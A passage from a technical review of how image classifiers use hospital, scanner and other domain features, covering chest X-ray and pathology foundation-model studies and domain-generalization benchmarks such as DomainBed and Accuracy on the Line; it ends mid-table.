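In the clearest experiments so far, researchers added the misleading cue to the data themselves. Real data contain their own cues, and nobody knows in advance what these are or how much a network relies on them. Studies of real data must therefore establish three separate things. A domain is decodable if a classifier can recognise it from the image or from the numbers that a network computes from the image. A diagnostic classifier uses the domain if its answers would change when the domain's traces in the image changed and the patient stayed the same. The use is harmful if the classifier is less accurate in a new domain than one that ignored those traces. A network has to be able to recognise a domain to use it, but it may recognise one without using it. Use can also be helpful, as with the habitat in wildlife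 photographs.

### Chest X-rays from three hospital systems

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) studied 158,323 chest X-rays. Of these, 112,120 came from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and 3,807 from a network of hospitals in Indiana. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the images had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% in Indiana.

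A network trained to identify the hospital system an image came from was right for 99.95% of the NIH test images, 99.98% of those from Mount Sinai and 95.6% of those from Indiana. One clue was the metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture to mark left or right, but the network could identify the hospital system without it. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, about 36 regions per image were each enough to identify NIH with at least 95% certainty.

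Even a single hospital can contain several domains. Another network distinguished portable X-rays taken on Mount Sinai's wards from those taken in its emergency department, with no errors on 6,254 test images. The researchers later found that the two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and that the hospital stored the emergency images with black and white reversed. Pneumonia was also more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%), so the type of scanner helped predict the diagnosis.

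Zech and colleagues trained networks to make the diagnosis using NIH images, Mount Sinai images or both, and kept the Indiana images for testing. They measured performance by the AUC, the probability that a network gives a randomly chosen ill patient a higher risk than a randomly chosen healthy one. The AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

| Training data | Test: NIH and Mount Sinai mixed | Test: NIH | Test: Mount Sinai | Test: Indiana |
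|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.773 | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.862 | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.931 | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.815 |

In three of the researchers' five comparisons, AUC was significantly lower on an outside system than on the training systems. The pooled network's AUC fell the most, from 0.931 on the mixed test to 0.815 in Indiana.

However, most of this drop is probably the loss of an advantage rather than harm. Recognising the hospital system helps in the mixed test, where a rule that ignores the X-ray and sorts patients by system already has an AUC of 0.861. It can't help to rank patients who all come from the same system, so no network could have kept this advantage in Indiana. On NIH images alone, or Mount Sinai images alone, the pooled network did about as well as the network trained only on that system. It also had the highest AUC of the three networks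 in Indiana, although Indiana had only 39 images with pneumonia, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.745 to 0.885.

The AUC can also hide harm, because it depends only on the order of the predicted risks. A network that underestimated every patient's risk by the same factor would keep its AUC but could lead doctors to send ill patients home. The predicted risks transferred badly. The calibration slope, which is 1 when a network's predictions match the observed frequencies, ranged from 0.047 for the Mount Sinai network on NIH images to 10.4 for the NIH network on Mount Sinai images.

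Comparing hospitals as they are can't show why a network does worse at one of them, because they differ in many ways at once. Mount Sinai's patients were 63 years old on average, compared with 47 at NIH and 50 in Indiana. Most of Mount Sinai's images were portable scans of inpatients, many of whom were too unstable to travel to the radiology department, while all the Indiana images were of outpatients. The labeling standard was also looser at Mount Sinai than in the other two collections, because an image counted as positive if the radiologist's report mentioned pneumonia as a possibility. Scanners, patients, severity and labels could each explain part of a difference in accuracy. A network can even do better on outside data than on data from the hospital where it was trained, for example if the outside labels are cleaner.

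To isolate one factor, the researchers ran an experiment. They drew five training sets, each with 10,000 patients from NIH and 10,000 from Mount Sinai, and kept the overall prevalence at 5%. Only the division of the cases between the two systems changed:

| Prevalence at NIH | Prevalence at Mount Sinai | AUC, both systems mixed | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
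| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

With equal prevalence, the network did about equally well on the two training systems and in Indiana. As the prevalences moved apart, performance on the training systems rose. This is good evidence that the network used features of the hospital system, because the experiment deliberately varied only the prevalences. The evidence that this reduced performance in Indiana is weaker. All four networks trained with unequal prevalences had a lower AUC there than the balanced one, by 0.03 to 0.09, but the published significance tests compare each network's results on the training systems with its Indiana results, not the Indiana results of different networks. Indiana had 39 cases, and the confidence intervals of the best and worst results there overlap widely (0.645 to 0.819 and 0.552 to 0.730).

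### Adding a second hospital

Compton and colleagues looked for harm from pooling at the hospitals that supplied the training data. They used the four chest X-ray collections whose prevalences appear above, each containing between 100,000 and 243,000 images. For each of nine labels, they trained one network on a single collection and another on that collection plus a second one, then tested both networks on both collections, for a total of 108 comparisons. They measured worst-group accuracy, where the four groups were the ill and the healthy patients of each hospital.

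Adding the second hospital lowered worst-group accuracy in 47 of the 108 comparisons, or 43%. This is surprising because the added hospital was part of the test. The larger amount of data also hid part of the harm. When the researchers cut the pooled training set to the size of the single-hospital set, worst-group accuracy fell in 51% of comparisons.

The networks' errors suggest that they used the hospital to predict disease. In 37 of the 47 cases, accuracy rose in the shortcut group (the patients whom the hospital alone would classify correctly) and fell in the leftover group. In 44 of the 47, the patients with the lowest accuracy were in the leftover group. This second result is weaker evidence, because the leftover group includes ill patients at the hospital where the disease is rare, and any network would have few examples of them to learn from.

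Adding a second hospital's data nearly always helped with cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart) but often hurt with pneumonia, although the prevalence of both varies widely between hospitals. Pneumonia is harder to see, with a median worst-group accuracy of 16%, compared with 36% for cardiomegaly. This fits the two-hospital calculation, in which the scanner's mark mattered more when the lung sign was less reliable. For most diseases, the loss was also larger when the disease was less common at the added hospital than at the original one. Adding the NIH collection, where most of the diseases are relatively rare, hurt in 59% of cases, compared with 33% for MIMIC.

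The pooled network had trained on data from both hospitals in the test, so these losses are not out-of-distribution (OOD) losses. Pooling can therefore reduce accuracy for a recognisable group of patients even without a new domain. The results don't measure how the networks would perform at a fifth hospital.

Discarding images to balance the prevalences raised worst-group accuracy in 45 of the 47 cases in which pooling had lowered it. But the balanced pool beat the single hospital's data in only 33 of those 47 cases, so in the other 14 it would still have been better not to add the second hospital's data. Where pooling had already helped, balancing lowered worst-group accuracy in 26 of 61 cases, probably because it discarded data. When the researchers held the size of the training set constant, balancing lowered worst-group accuracy in only 16% of all comparisons.

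Balancing can also fail because it makes the hospital and the diagnosis independent only in the pool as a whole. If an image doesn't completely reveal its hospital, the two can still be related among images that look alike. Balancing failed most often for atelectasis (a collapsed part of the lung), and the hospital was also least decodable from those networks, at 93% compared with 99%. A domain that is harder to decode is therefore not always less harmful to accuracy.

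### Where a network stores the hospital

Compton and colleagues also examined the embeddings of their networks. An embedding is the list of numbers (here 1,024) that a network computes for an image just before its last layer. A linear classifier could tell from these numbers which hospital an image came from with nearly perfect accuracy, even for pairs of hospitals that the network had not been trained on. Its accuracy was only 70% to 80% when it used the same numbers to detect the disease, which the network had been trained to find. A square of 8 × 8 pixels from the centre of the image itself was enough to tell, 99.6% of the time, whether the image came from one of MIMIC and CheXpert or from one of NIH and PadChest.

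The researchers checked whether information about the hospital was confined to a few numbers in each embedding, which could then be deleted. In a small sample covering three diseases and three pairs of hospitals, the linear classifier gave roughly equal weight to every number, so the information was spread across the whole embedding. This doesn't rule out other ways of removing it, since it could lie mostly along a single direction that involves every coordinate.

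These tests show only that the hospital can be decoded from the networks. A network preserves many differences between images whether or not its answers depend on them. The networks trained on one collection encoded the hospital too, although all their training images came from the same hospital, so this information couldn't have helped them in training. Compton and colleagues also cite earlier work in which the embeddings of an untrained network with random weights tended to group X-rays by scanner.

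### Lymph-node slides and wildlife cameras

Chest X-ray studies often compare a few hospitals in different combinations. The WILDS benchmark of Koh, Sagawa and colleagues instead fixes the training and test domains, so that different methods can be compared on the same task. Two of its datasets have become standard examples.

Camelyon17 contains about 456,000 patches cut from 50 slides of lymph nodes, ten from each of five hospitals. The classifier decides whether the centre of a patch contains tumour. Three hospitals supply the training data, a fourth supplies the data for choosing settings, and the fifth supplies the test data. The hospitals differ in stain colour, patients' cancer stages, tissue preparation and scanners.

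iWildCam contains about 203,000 photographs from 323 camera traps, and the task is to name the animal or to recognise that there is none. The test uses 48 cameras that supplied no training images. Besides their backgrounds, the cameras differ in angle and lighting. Some species appear in front of only a few cameras, so a network can associate them with a particular bush or rock.

Koh and colleagues reported the following results for ordinary pooled training:

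| Dataset and measure | ID | OOD | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17, accuracy | 93.2% | 70.3% | 22.9 |
| iWildCam, accuracy | 75.7% | 71.6% | 4.1 |
| iWildCam, macro F1 | 47.0 | 31.0 | 16.0 |

An F1 score combines the share of a species' photographs that the classifier finds with the share of its identifications of that species that are right. Macro F1 averages this score over all species, so a rare species counts as much as a common one. The gap in macro F1 is about four times as large as the gap in accuracy, so performance drops mainly on rare species.

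On Camelyon17, OOD accuracy had a standard deviation of 6.4 points between training runs that differed only in their random starting point. OoD-Bench also used ordinary training and got 94.7%, but with a different network and different settings. The 23-point gap is therefore specific to one way of training on these slides.

Both gaps could also arise because the tumours and animals themselves are harder to recognise in the new domains, so neither gap shows that the classifier used the stain or the background. Changing only the suspected feature gives better evidence. Gao and colleagues did this by altering stain colours or swapping backgrounds in the training images, which raised OOD performance on both datasets.

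### Does large-scale pretraining remove the problem?

Many pathology laboratories now start from a foundation model, a large network that others have trained on a huge number of images, instead of training their own from scratch. They use its embeddings as inputs to a small classifier. The foundation model's training is usually self-supervised, meaning that it learns from images without diagnoses, for example by giving similar embeddings to two altered copies of the same image. A model trained on slides from many laboratories might have learned to ignore differences in stains and scanners.

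De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested ten publicly available models on 2,000 patches of tissue. The patches came from five medical centres and showed five types of cancer, each from a different organ. Not every centre had every type, but each combination of centre and cancer type in the data had the same number of patches.

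A simple classifier (logistic regression) on the embeddings identified the centre with 93.2% to 99.3% accuracy, depending on the model. The same method identified the type of cancer (breast, colon, liver, lung or stomach) with 68.9% to 83.0% accuracy. The figures can be compared because both tasks have five possible answers.

To measure which of the two dominates an embedding, de Jong and colleagues introduced the robustness index. For each patch, they found the 50 other patches with the most similar embeddings, its nearest neighbours, and then computed

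R = (number of neighbours with the same cancer type) / (number of neighbours from the same centre)

where both numbers are totals over all patches. If an average patch shares its cancer type with 32 of its neighbours and its centre with 40, the index is 0.8. A value below 1 means that the centre has more influence than the cancer type on which patches lie close together. Phikon-v2 scored 0.74, UNI 0.88 and UNI2-h 0.93. Only Virchow2 exceeded 1, with 1.2.

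The researchers describe the ideal value as infinite, but an embedding could reach it only if no patch had a neighbour from its own centre. With their data, an embedding that sorted the cancer types perfectly and ignored the centre would score about 4, because on average a quarter of a patch's neighbours would come from its own centre by chance. An embedding that arranged the patches at random would score about 1. The index therefore means little unless we also know how well the embedding predicts the cancer type.

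De Jong and colleagues then tested whether the centre affects classification, using a classifier that gives each patch the most common cancer type among its nearest neighbours. For breast and colon cancer, for which all five centres had supplied patches, they checked where the misleading neighbours came from when the classifier made a mistake. If the centre made no difference, about one in five of these neighbours would come from the patch's own centre. The share was higher for every model. With Phikon-v2 it was over 95% for the closest neighbours, so a colon patch mistaken for breast tissue was usually closest to breast patches from the same centre.

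This is good evidence that a nearest-neighbour classifier, which compares whole embeddings, uses the centre's traces. Logistic regression can give those traces less weight. But the patches it misclassified were often ones that the nearest-neighbour method got wrong because of the centre, so the centre probably still influenced it somewhat.

The study has no unseen centres, so it doesn't measure out-of-distribution accuracy. De Jong and colleagues observe that when the centre was easier to predict from a model's embeddings, the model also tended to predict the cancer type better. They suspect that some of that accuracy depends on the centre and would disappear elsewhere. Alternatively, more detailed embeddings may record both the centre and the cancer type more accurately. Only a test at new centres could distinguish between these explanations.

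### When each institution supplies only one diagnosis

Lin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Institution-Specific Bias in Pathology Foundation Models*, tested what happens in new domains. They used the models UNI, Prov-GigaPath and Virchow with slides from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public archive that many institutions contributed to. A classifier picked the right one of 12 institutions 52% to 72% of the time from lung tissue, and the right one of 8 between 74% and 79% of the time from kidney tissue. Standardising the stain colours of breast tissue lowered the accuracy of identifying the institution with UNI from 67.5% to 50.0%. That is still far above chance for 13 institutions, so colour is only part of what distinguishes them.

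The researchers then trained diagnostic classifiers on the embeddings and tested them in three OOD settings:

1. The test slides come from institutions that supplied no training data.
2. Each training institution supplies only one class, for example only one subtype of lung cancer. The test slides come from other institutions.
3. Training is as in setting 2, but the test uses the same institutions with their classes exchanged. An institution that supplied only subtype A in training now supplies only subtype B.

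For each setting there is a baseline with the same slides, in which every institution contributes to both training and testing. Setting 3 needs a smaller selection of slides and so has its own baseline. These are the results for whole slides with UNI:

| Task | Baseline | New institutions (setting 1) | Baseline for setting 3 | Classes exchanged (setting 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung cancer subtype | 94.8% | 93.3% | 94.3% | 79.6% |
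| Kidney cancer subtype | 94.8% | 86.7% | 94.7% | 69.2% |
| Soft-tissue sarcoma subtype | 95.9% | 87.5% | 94.0% | 22.4% |
| TP53 mutation in lung cancer | 68.8% | 50.1% | 67.0% | 29.2% |
| IDH1 mutation in brain tumours | 91.8% | 75.9% | 91.1% | 29.2% |

Setting 3 shows most clearly that classifiers use domain features. They score far below 50% on three of the tasks, each of which has only two classes. A classifier that had learned nothing would score around 50%, so these must have relied on features of the institution that misled them. The drop is smallest for lung cancer subtypes, which are easy to recognise from the tissue, and larger for mutations, which leave only subtle traces under the microscope. As with the chest X-rays, the domain affects the result most when the object features are weak.

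But a complete exchange of classes would not occur in practice, and Lin and colleagues regard setting 1 as the usual clinical situation. In that setting the losses are mostly moderate, except for the TP53 mutation, where accuracy at new institutions is no better than guessing. The baseline accuracy of 68.8% for TP53 may therefore have come largely from recognising institutions rather than the tumour itself.

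Setting 2 is the closest to a test of harm in a new domain, because the institution is a misleading cue in training but the test doesn't reverse its link to the label. Lin and colleagues ran it on small patches of lung and kidney tissue. Accuracy was 3 to 10 points lower than in setting 1 in five of the six combinations of tissue and model. In the sixth, Virchow on kidney tissue, it was 2 points higher. The two settings divide the images differently, so the comparison isn't exact, but most of the results suggest a real, limited loss of accuracy.

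Searching for similar images also became less accurate. When UNI was used to search an archive, the most similar image showed the right type of cancer 74.1% of the time, but only 56.9% of the time if the archive had no images from the same institution as the query image. Exchanging the classes made hardly any further difference, as one would expect, because this kind of search doesn't learn a link between institutions and diagnoses.

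### Decodable but hardly used

Lin and colleagues suspected that self-supervised training was responsible, because it rewards a network for recording any difference between images. To test this, they trained two small networks of the same design on the same images. The self-supervised network identified which institution lung tissue came from with 79.3% accuracy, compared with 68.4% for the network trained on cancer-type labels.

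They also tested CONCH, a model trained to match images of tissue with written descriptions, which rarely mention the scanner. With the classes exchanged, CONCH fell only from 93.3% to 90.2% on lung cancer subtypes, while the other three models fell to between 77% and 80%. On kidney cancer, CONCH fell from 93.1% to 84.4%, and the others fell to between 67% and 74%.

For lung tissue, the institution could be decoded from CONCH's embeddings with 63.0% accuracy, compared with 59.1% for Prov-GigaPath and 52.0% for Virchow. Yet CONCH's classifier relied on the institution less than theirs did. One plausible reason is that the diagnosis is easier to read from CONCH's embeddings, so the institution is less useful to the classifier. How well a domain can be decoded is therefore a poor guide to how much accuracy a classifier will lose.

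Retraining with diagnoses also helped. Lin and colleagues added a small number of adjustable weights to UNI and trained them on the diagnostic task. With the classes exchanged, this raised accuracy on patches from 44.6% to 65.5% for lung tissue and from 72.2% to 84.5% for kidney tissue. In the same setting, standardising stain colours on kidney patches raised accuracy for Prov-GigaPath from 52.1% to 63.9% but lowered it for UNI from 72.2% to 58.9%.

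### Newer models and re-tests

A larger study, *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology* (Kömen, de Jong and colleagues, 2026), has since confirmed the main finding. It introduced PathoROB, a public benchmark covering 28 biological classes from 34 medical centres, and found robustness deficits in all 20 models tested. Models with a lower robustness index also tended to generalise less well, a link between embedding and performance that the earlier study of ten models could not show. BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where several of the researchers work, reports that the hospital could be decoded with 88% to 98% accuracy. It also describes a classifier that confidently labelled a clearly malignant patch as normal because the patch came from a hospital that the classifier associated with healthy tissue.

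Scale seems to help. According to BIFOLD, the best performers were larger models trained on more varied data and models trained on both images and text. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) cites a correlation of 0.692 between the amount of training data and robustness from Kömen and colleagues, whose robustness scores ranged from 0.463 to 0.877. These scores can't be compared with Virchow2's index of 1.2, because PathoROB uses different data and apparently a different scale. A correlation across 20 models also can't separate the effect of the amount of data from the effects of its variety or the training method, since developers tend to change all three together.

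Further training can raise the scores of existing models. In *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026), the PathoROB index rose for every model, by between 0.048 and 0.366, and most ended up near 0.9. The weakest models had the most room to improve. A small drawback was that patches in one of the benchmark's datasets had slightly fewer neighbours of their own class. In *Low-Rank Adaptations for increased Generalization in Foundation Model features*, Bøe, Kleppe and colleagues (2026) used strongly altered images to train a small add-on to a foundation model, and the resulting classifiers showed fewer signs of information specific to one dataset. Both methods improve what the embedding contains or emphasises, but, as the CONCH results show, accuracy at a new hospital needn't improve equally.

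Studies also disagree about which current model is the most robust. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) ranked 20 models by a new measure and found nearly the same order on three benchmarks, with a correlation of about 0.90. But *A protocol for evaluating robustness to H&E staining variation* found a different order when it simulated changes of stain and measured how classifiers for a genetic marker responded. UNI2-h and H-Optimus-1 were more robust than Virchow2, contrary to earlier reports. Simulating a stain changes one feature of a laboratory, whereas comparing real centres changes all of them, so a model could do well on one test and badly on the other. Robustness also depends on the classifier built on the foundation model. One of the three most robust classifiers in the staining study used CTransPath, an older foundation model that is itself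 among the less robust.

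## If domain features do harm, why does ordinary training often win on benchmarks?

The studies of X-rays and tissue slides suggest that networks use traces of the domain and sometimes lose accuracy because of it. But two large sets of experiments, published in 2020 and 2021, mostly did not find that methods that remove those traces beat ordinary pooled training in new domains, or that the classifiers that do best in the training domains often do badly elsewhere. We would expect both if the loss were large and common.

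### DomainBed

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared pooled training (ERM) with eight methods designed for new domains. Most of these methods are meant to produce features that either look alike in every training domain or support the same classifier in all of them. The comparison used seven image datasets. Five appeared above: Colored MNIST, Rotated MNIST, PACS, Office-Home and Terra Incognita. The others were VLCS, which combines four photograph collections, and DomainNet, which has pictures in several styles.

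Their software, DomainBed, trains a network on all but one domain of a dataset and tests it on the remaining one, repeating this for each domain. For each method and test domain, the researchers tried 20 random combinations of training settings, and they ran the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total. They wanted to compare the methods fairly, because earlier papers had used different networks and different ways of choosing settings, and some didn't explain how they had chosen them.

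With this care, ERM beat the best published results on the four datasets for which they listed one. On PACS, for example, it scored 85.7% against 84.5%, and on Office-Home 67.5% against 65.5%. None of the eight specialised methods beat ERM's average by more than one percentage point:

| Data used to choose the settings | ERM, all datasets | Best other method, all datasets | ERM, Colored MNIST | IRM, Colored MNIST |
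|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out images from the training domains | 67.0% | 67.2% (CORAL) | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| Each training domain left out in turn | 63.8% | 64.7% (MMD) | 34.2% | 36.3% |
| Images from the test domain | 68.9% | 69.4% (MMD) | 58.5% | 70.2% |

CORAL and MMD match the distributions of features across domains. The last row uses images from the test domain, so Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz don't consider it a valid way to compare methods, but it shows what the networks could have achieved with better settings.

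Ordinary training fails badly on Colored MNIST, yet it seems to do no worse than IRM in the first row because each figure is an average over three hidden domains, and colour misleads the network in only one of them. As calculated earlier, the best pooled rule scores 10% when the hidden domain is the one with reversed colours. When either of the other two is hidden, the training data includes the reversed domain, so colour agrees with the label in about half of the training images. The best rule then follows the digit and scores 75%. The average of 10%, 75% and 75% is 53.3%, close to ERM's actual 52.0%, so ERM's result is consistent with complete failure in one domain and success in two.

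IRM scores no better in the first row because of how the settings are chosen. On held-out images from the domains with 80% and 90% agreement, using colour gives higher accuracy than ignoring it, so choosing the most accurate network on those images means choosing one that uses colour, whatever method trained it. Choosing settings on the test domain avoids this, and IRM then beats ERM by 11.7 points. But IRM's average over all seven datasets is only 0.3 points above ERM's, because it trails ERM by 5.6 points on DomainNet and by less on four others.

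*Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) makes a similar point about averages by adding a fourth domain to Colored MNIST. When colour again mostly agreed with the label in the added domain, accuracy on the worst domain remained far below that on the typical one, but when colour mostly disagreed, accuracies across the domains were much closer together. A benchmark's results therefore depend on which domains its designers include and whether they report the worst domain or the mean.

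### What a tie with ordinary training can mean

A specialised method may fail to beat ERM because it doesn't remove the domain features, or because removing them brings no benefit on that dataset. DomainBed can't separate these explanations, since it measures accuracy and not which features the networks use. In OoD-Bench, Ye and colleagues estimated a correlation shift of zero for PACS, Office-Home and Terra Incognita. This favours the second explanation for those datasets, because a method that protects against reversed correlations has little to protect against there.

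Data augmentation also gave ERM in DomainBed some protection against domain features. For every dataset except the two made from handwritten digits, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz randomly changed the crop and colour of training images and occasionally converted them to grey. They describe such changes as a way of removing features, because a network can't rely on a property that changes at random. They therefore tested pooled training with strong augmentation and a large pretrained network, which is better protected against domain features than the pooled learner in the theory. They also wrote that their result did not refute earlier work, since competing methods might improve with the same techniques.

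Later work has mostly supported this conclusion. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) attributes most of the gains in earlier papers to inconsistent evaluation. It also reports that DomainBed has grown to 14 algorithms. The 2025 paper that introduced OODSelect (described below) cites several studies in which no method consistently beat ERM on DomainBed or WILDS.

Benchmark scores have nevertheless risen a great deal. Teterwak, Saito and colleagues point out that recent methods start from networks pretrained on images from across the web, so it is unclear whether the methods have improved or only the starting networks. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) raises a related objection to DomainBed. The test domain is supposed to be unseen, but the usual definition of the task doesn't mention pretrained weights, which could already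 carry information about that domain. For example, if the pretraining images include thousands of sketches, then sketches aren't a new domain for the network, even if the benchmark uses them only for testing.

### Accuracy on the line

The other observation concerns only ordinary classifiers. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained many different models on the same data, tested each on new examples from the training distribution and on a shifted dataset, and plotted one accuracy against the other. Their more than 3,000 models ranged from nearest-neighbour classifiers to large neural networks.

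On many datasets the points fell close to a rising straight line, so a model with higher ID accuracy nearly always had higher OOD accuracy too. R² measures how closely the points follow the line, from 0 for no linear relationship to 1 for a perfect fit:

| Training data | Shifted data | R² | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small photographs | CIFAR-10.2, a repeat of the same collection process | 0.997 | 1,060 |
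| ImageNet, a large photograph collection | ImageNet-V2, likewise a repeat | 0.996 | 219 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Satellite images, 2016–2018 | 0.984 | 162 |
| Rendered images of household objects | The same with other lighting and textures | 0.975 | 39 |
| iWildCam, models pretrained on ImageNet | New cameras | 0.881 | 66 |
| iWildCam, models trained from scratch | New cameras | 0.536 | 63 |

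Making a model larger, training it for longer or giving it more of the same data moved it along the line and rarely off it. If models were more accurate because they used features that fail on new domains, we would expect at least some of them to get worse on new domains as their accuracy on the original domain rose.

The line is straight only after a probit transform, which replaces each accuracy with Φ⁻¹(accuracy), the value that a standard normal variable falls below with that probability. A slope below 1 on this scale can still mean a large loss of accuracy. With a slope of 0.7 and a line through 50% on both axes, models with 80%, 95% and 99% ID accuracy have OOD accuracies of about 72%, 88% and 95%. All three lose accuracy in the new domain, but their order stays the same.

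Miller and colleagues also report exceptions to the relationship between ID and OOD accuracy, including the hospital dataset Camelyon17. Among models with about 95% ID accuracy on these tissue slides, OOD accuracy ranged from about 50%, which is chance, to 95%. Strong augmentation reduced this variation, but averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove it, and pretraining on ImageNet did not make the relationship any tighter. Of the datasets in the table, only the satellite images and the iWildCam wildlife camera images come from ordinary use in the field, and iWildCam gives the two weakest fits. Apart from the satellite images, the nearly perfect fits come from repeated collections and artificial changes, so the table is less informative about hospitals than one might expect from the number of models.

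### Why a shift can leave the line intact

Miller and colleagues offer a simple model of the phenomenon. There are two equally common classes, y = +1 and y = −1, and an input has d features with mean μy and independent normal noise of standard deviation σ. In the new domain, the mean vector and the noise become

μ′ = αμ + βΔ, and σ′ = γσ

where α, β and γ are positive numbers and Δ is a random direction of length 1. For any linear classifier that was trained without knowledge of Δ, they prove that with probability at least 1 − δ

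|Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) − (α/γ) Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy)| ≤ (β/(γσ)) × √(2 ln(2/δ)/d)

The slope of the line is α/γ, where α measures how much the signal shrinks and γ measures how much the noise grows. The right-hand side bounds how far a classifier can lie from the line. With β = 0.5, γ = σ = 1, δ = 0.05 and 100,000 features, this bound is about 0.004, too small to see on a plot.

The proof assumes that the shift Δ points in a random direction. In a space of many dimensions, such a direction is almost certainly nearly perpendicular to the classifier's weights, so the displacement βΔ hardly changes any score. A spurious feature breaks this assumption. If scanner contrast predicts illness in training but not at the new hospital, the data move along a direction to which the classifier gives weight. Miller and colleagues find that the line can disappear in the extreme case, where an adversary who knows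 the classifiers chooses Δ. Their theorem therefore explains accuracy on the line only when the shift is unrelated to what the classifier learned.

Differences in training can also break the positive correlation between ID and OOD accuracy. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show that wrong labels together with irrelevant features can be enough to make it negative. In their account, spurious features make this worse by obscuring the more complex features of the object. This agrees with Qiao and Low's finding that wrong labels increase reliance on spurious features.

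### The objection that benchmarks contain no harmful shift

Salaudeen and colleagues argue that ERM succeeds and accuracy on the line appears because most benchmarks contain no shift that would make a spurious feature harmful. They call such benchmarks misspecified, meaning that they can't test what their users want to test. They derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal a model's reliance on spurious features, and conclude that accuracy on the line disappears when these conditions hold. An earlier workshop paper from the same group, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, gives one such condition: the correlation between the non-causal features and the label must reverse in the new domain, or its signal must become weak enough relative to the noise.

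The two-feature model used earlier to calculate accuracy loss shows what "sufficiently" involves. There, m is the strength of the domain feature, the training domains have m = 2, and the feature starts to do harm when m falls below about 0.62. Suppose that four classifiers give the domain feature different weights relative to the object feature:

| Weight of the domain feature relative to the object feature | ID accuracy (m = 2) | New domain, m = 1 | New domain, m = 0 | New domain, m = −2 |
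|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| 0.5 | 96.3% | 91.0% | 81.4% | 50.0% |
| 1 | 98.3% | 92.1% | 76.0% | 24.0% |
| 2 | 98.7% | 91.0% | 67.3% | 9.0% |

At m = 1 the feature has lost half its strength, yet the classifiers that use it still do better than the one that doesn't, and OOD accuracy mostly rises with ID accuracy. A benchmark with this shift would reward ordinary training. At m = 0 and m = −2, every gain in ID accuracy comes with a loss of accuracy in the new domain. A correlation can change a lot without changing enough to do harm, which may also explain why OoD-Bench estimated a large correlation shift for ImageNet-V2 while Miller and colleagues found an almost perfectly linear relationship between ID and OOD accuracy on it.

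The converse argument, that a rising line rules out a harmful shift, doesn't follow. In the table, the classifiers differ only in how much they rely on the domain feature. Real collections of models also differ in general quality, because some networks extract every feature more accurately than others. Suppose instead that all the classifiers use the weights in the last row, but each sees both features through a different amount of extra noise. The noise shrinks ID and OOD scores by the same factor, so on the probit scale

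Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) = ((1 + 2m)/5) × Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy)

This is a perfect line, and it rises whenever m is above −0.5. At m = 0 its slope is 0.2, even though every classifier on it would do better in the new domain if it ignored the domain feature. Accuracy on the line is therefore weak evidence against harm unless the models differ in how much they rely on the domain. Teney and colleagues used a more varied set of models and found inverse correlations on some real datasets, which fits this explanation.

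Salaudeen and colleagues examined leading OOD datasets and found that most still show accuracy on the line and only a few are well specified. Colored MNIST with the reversed domain held out clearly meets the condition, because its designers reversed the colours on purpose. By contrast, the OODSelect paper reports correlations between ID and OOD accuracy of 0.89 for Terra Incognita, 0.81 for the sketches in PACS and 0.86 for a collection of chest X-rays. These are looser fits than most of those in the table from Miller and colleagues, since a correlation of 0.86 corresponds to an R² of only 0.74. Camelyon17 is hard to place because Miller and colleagues found no precise trend on it, whereas the OODSelect paper, which counts any correlation above 0.3 as accuracy on the line, lists it among the datasets with a positive correlation.

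In Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*, Salaudeen criticises a tendency to assume that ordinary training on very large datasets guarantees accuracy in use. The paper's argument supports this criticism, because a test without a harmful shift can't show that a model will be accurate at a hospital that has one. It is less clear that the datasets themselves are "misspecified". WILDS contains real changes of hospital and camera, so if spurious features rarely do harm there, that is a finding about those changes. A benchmark chosen because spurious features fail on it is better for testing a method that removes them, but less useful for estimating how often the method is needed.

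### Finding the images on which better models do worse

Classifiers with higher ID accuracy can be more accurate on a whole test set but less accurate on part of it. In an invented example, a test set has 60 images of one kind and 40 of another. A classifier with 80% ID accuracy is right for 30 of the 60 and 28 of the 40, or 58% overall. A second classifier, with 90% ID accuracy, is right for 48 of the 60 and only 20 of the 40, but its overall accuracy is higher, at 68%.

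*Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* introduces OODSelect, a method that searches for such images without knowing in advance what they have in common. It works as follows:

1. Train hundreds or thousands of different models on the training domains, and measure the ID accuracy of each.
2. Record in a large table which OOD examples each model classifies correctly.
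3. Fix a subset size S, and give every OOD example a number between 0 and 1 for how far it belongs to the subset.
4. Adjust these numbers by gradient descent to make the correlation between ID accuracy and accuracy on the subset as low as possible, with a penalty that keeps their sum close to S.

The models' answers never change during the search, only the choice of examples. Trying every possible subset would take far too long, so the method isn't guaranteed to find the best one. The researchers counted a correlation below −0.3 as an inverse relationship, and these were the largest subsets they found with one:

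| Test data | OOD examples | Largest subset with an inverse relationship | Share of examples | Models |
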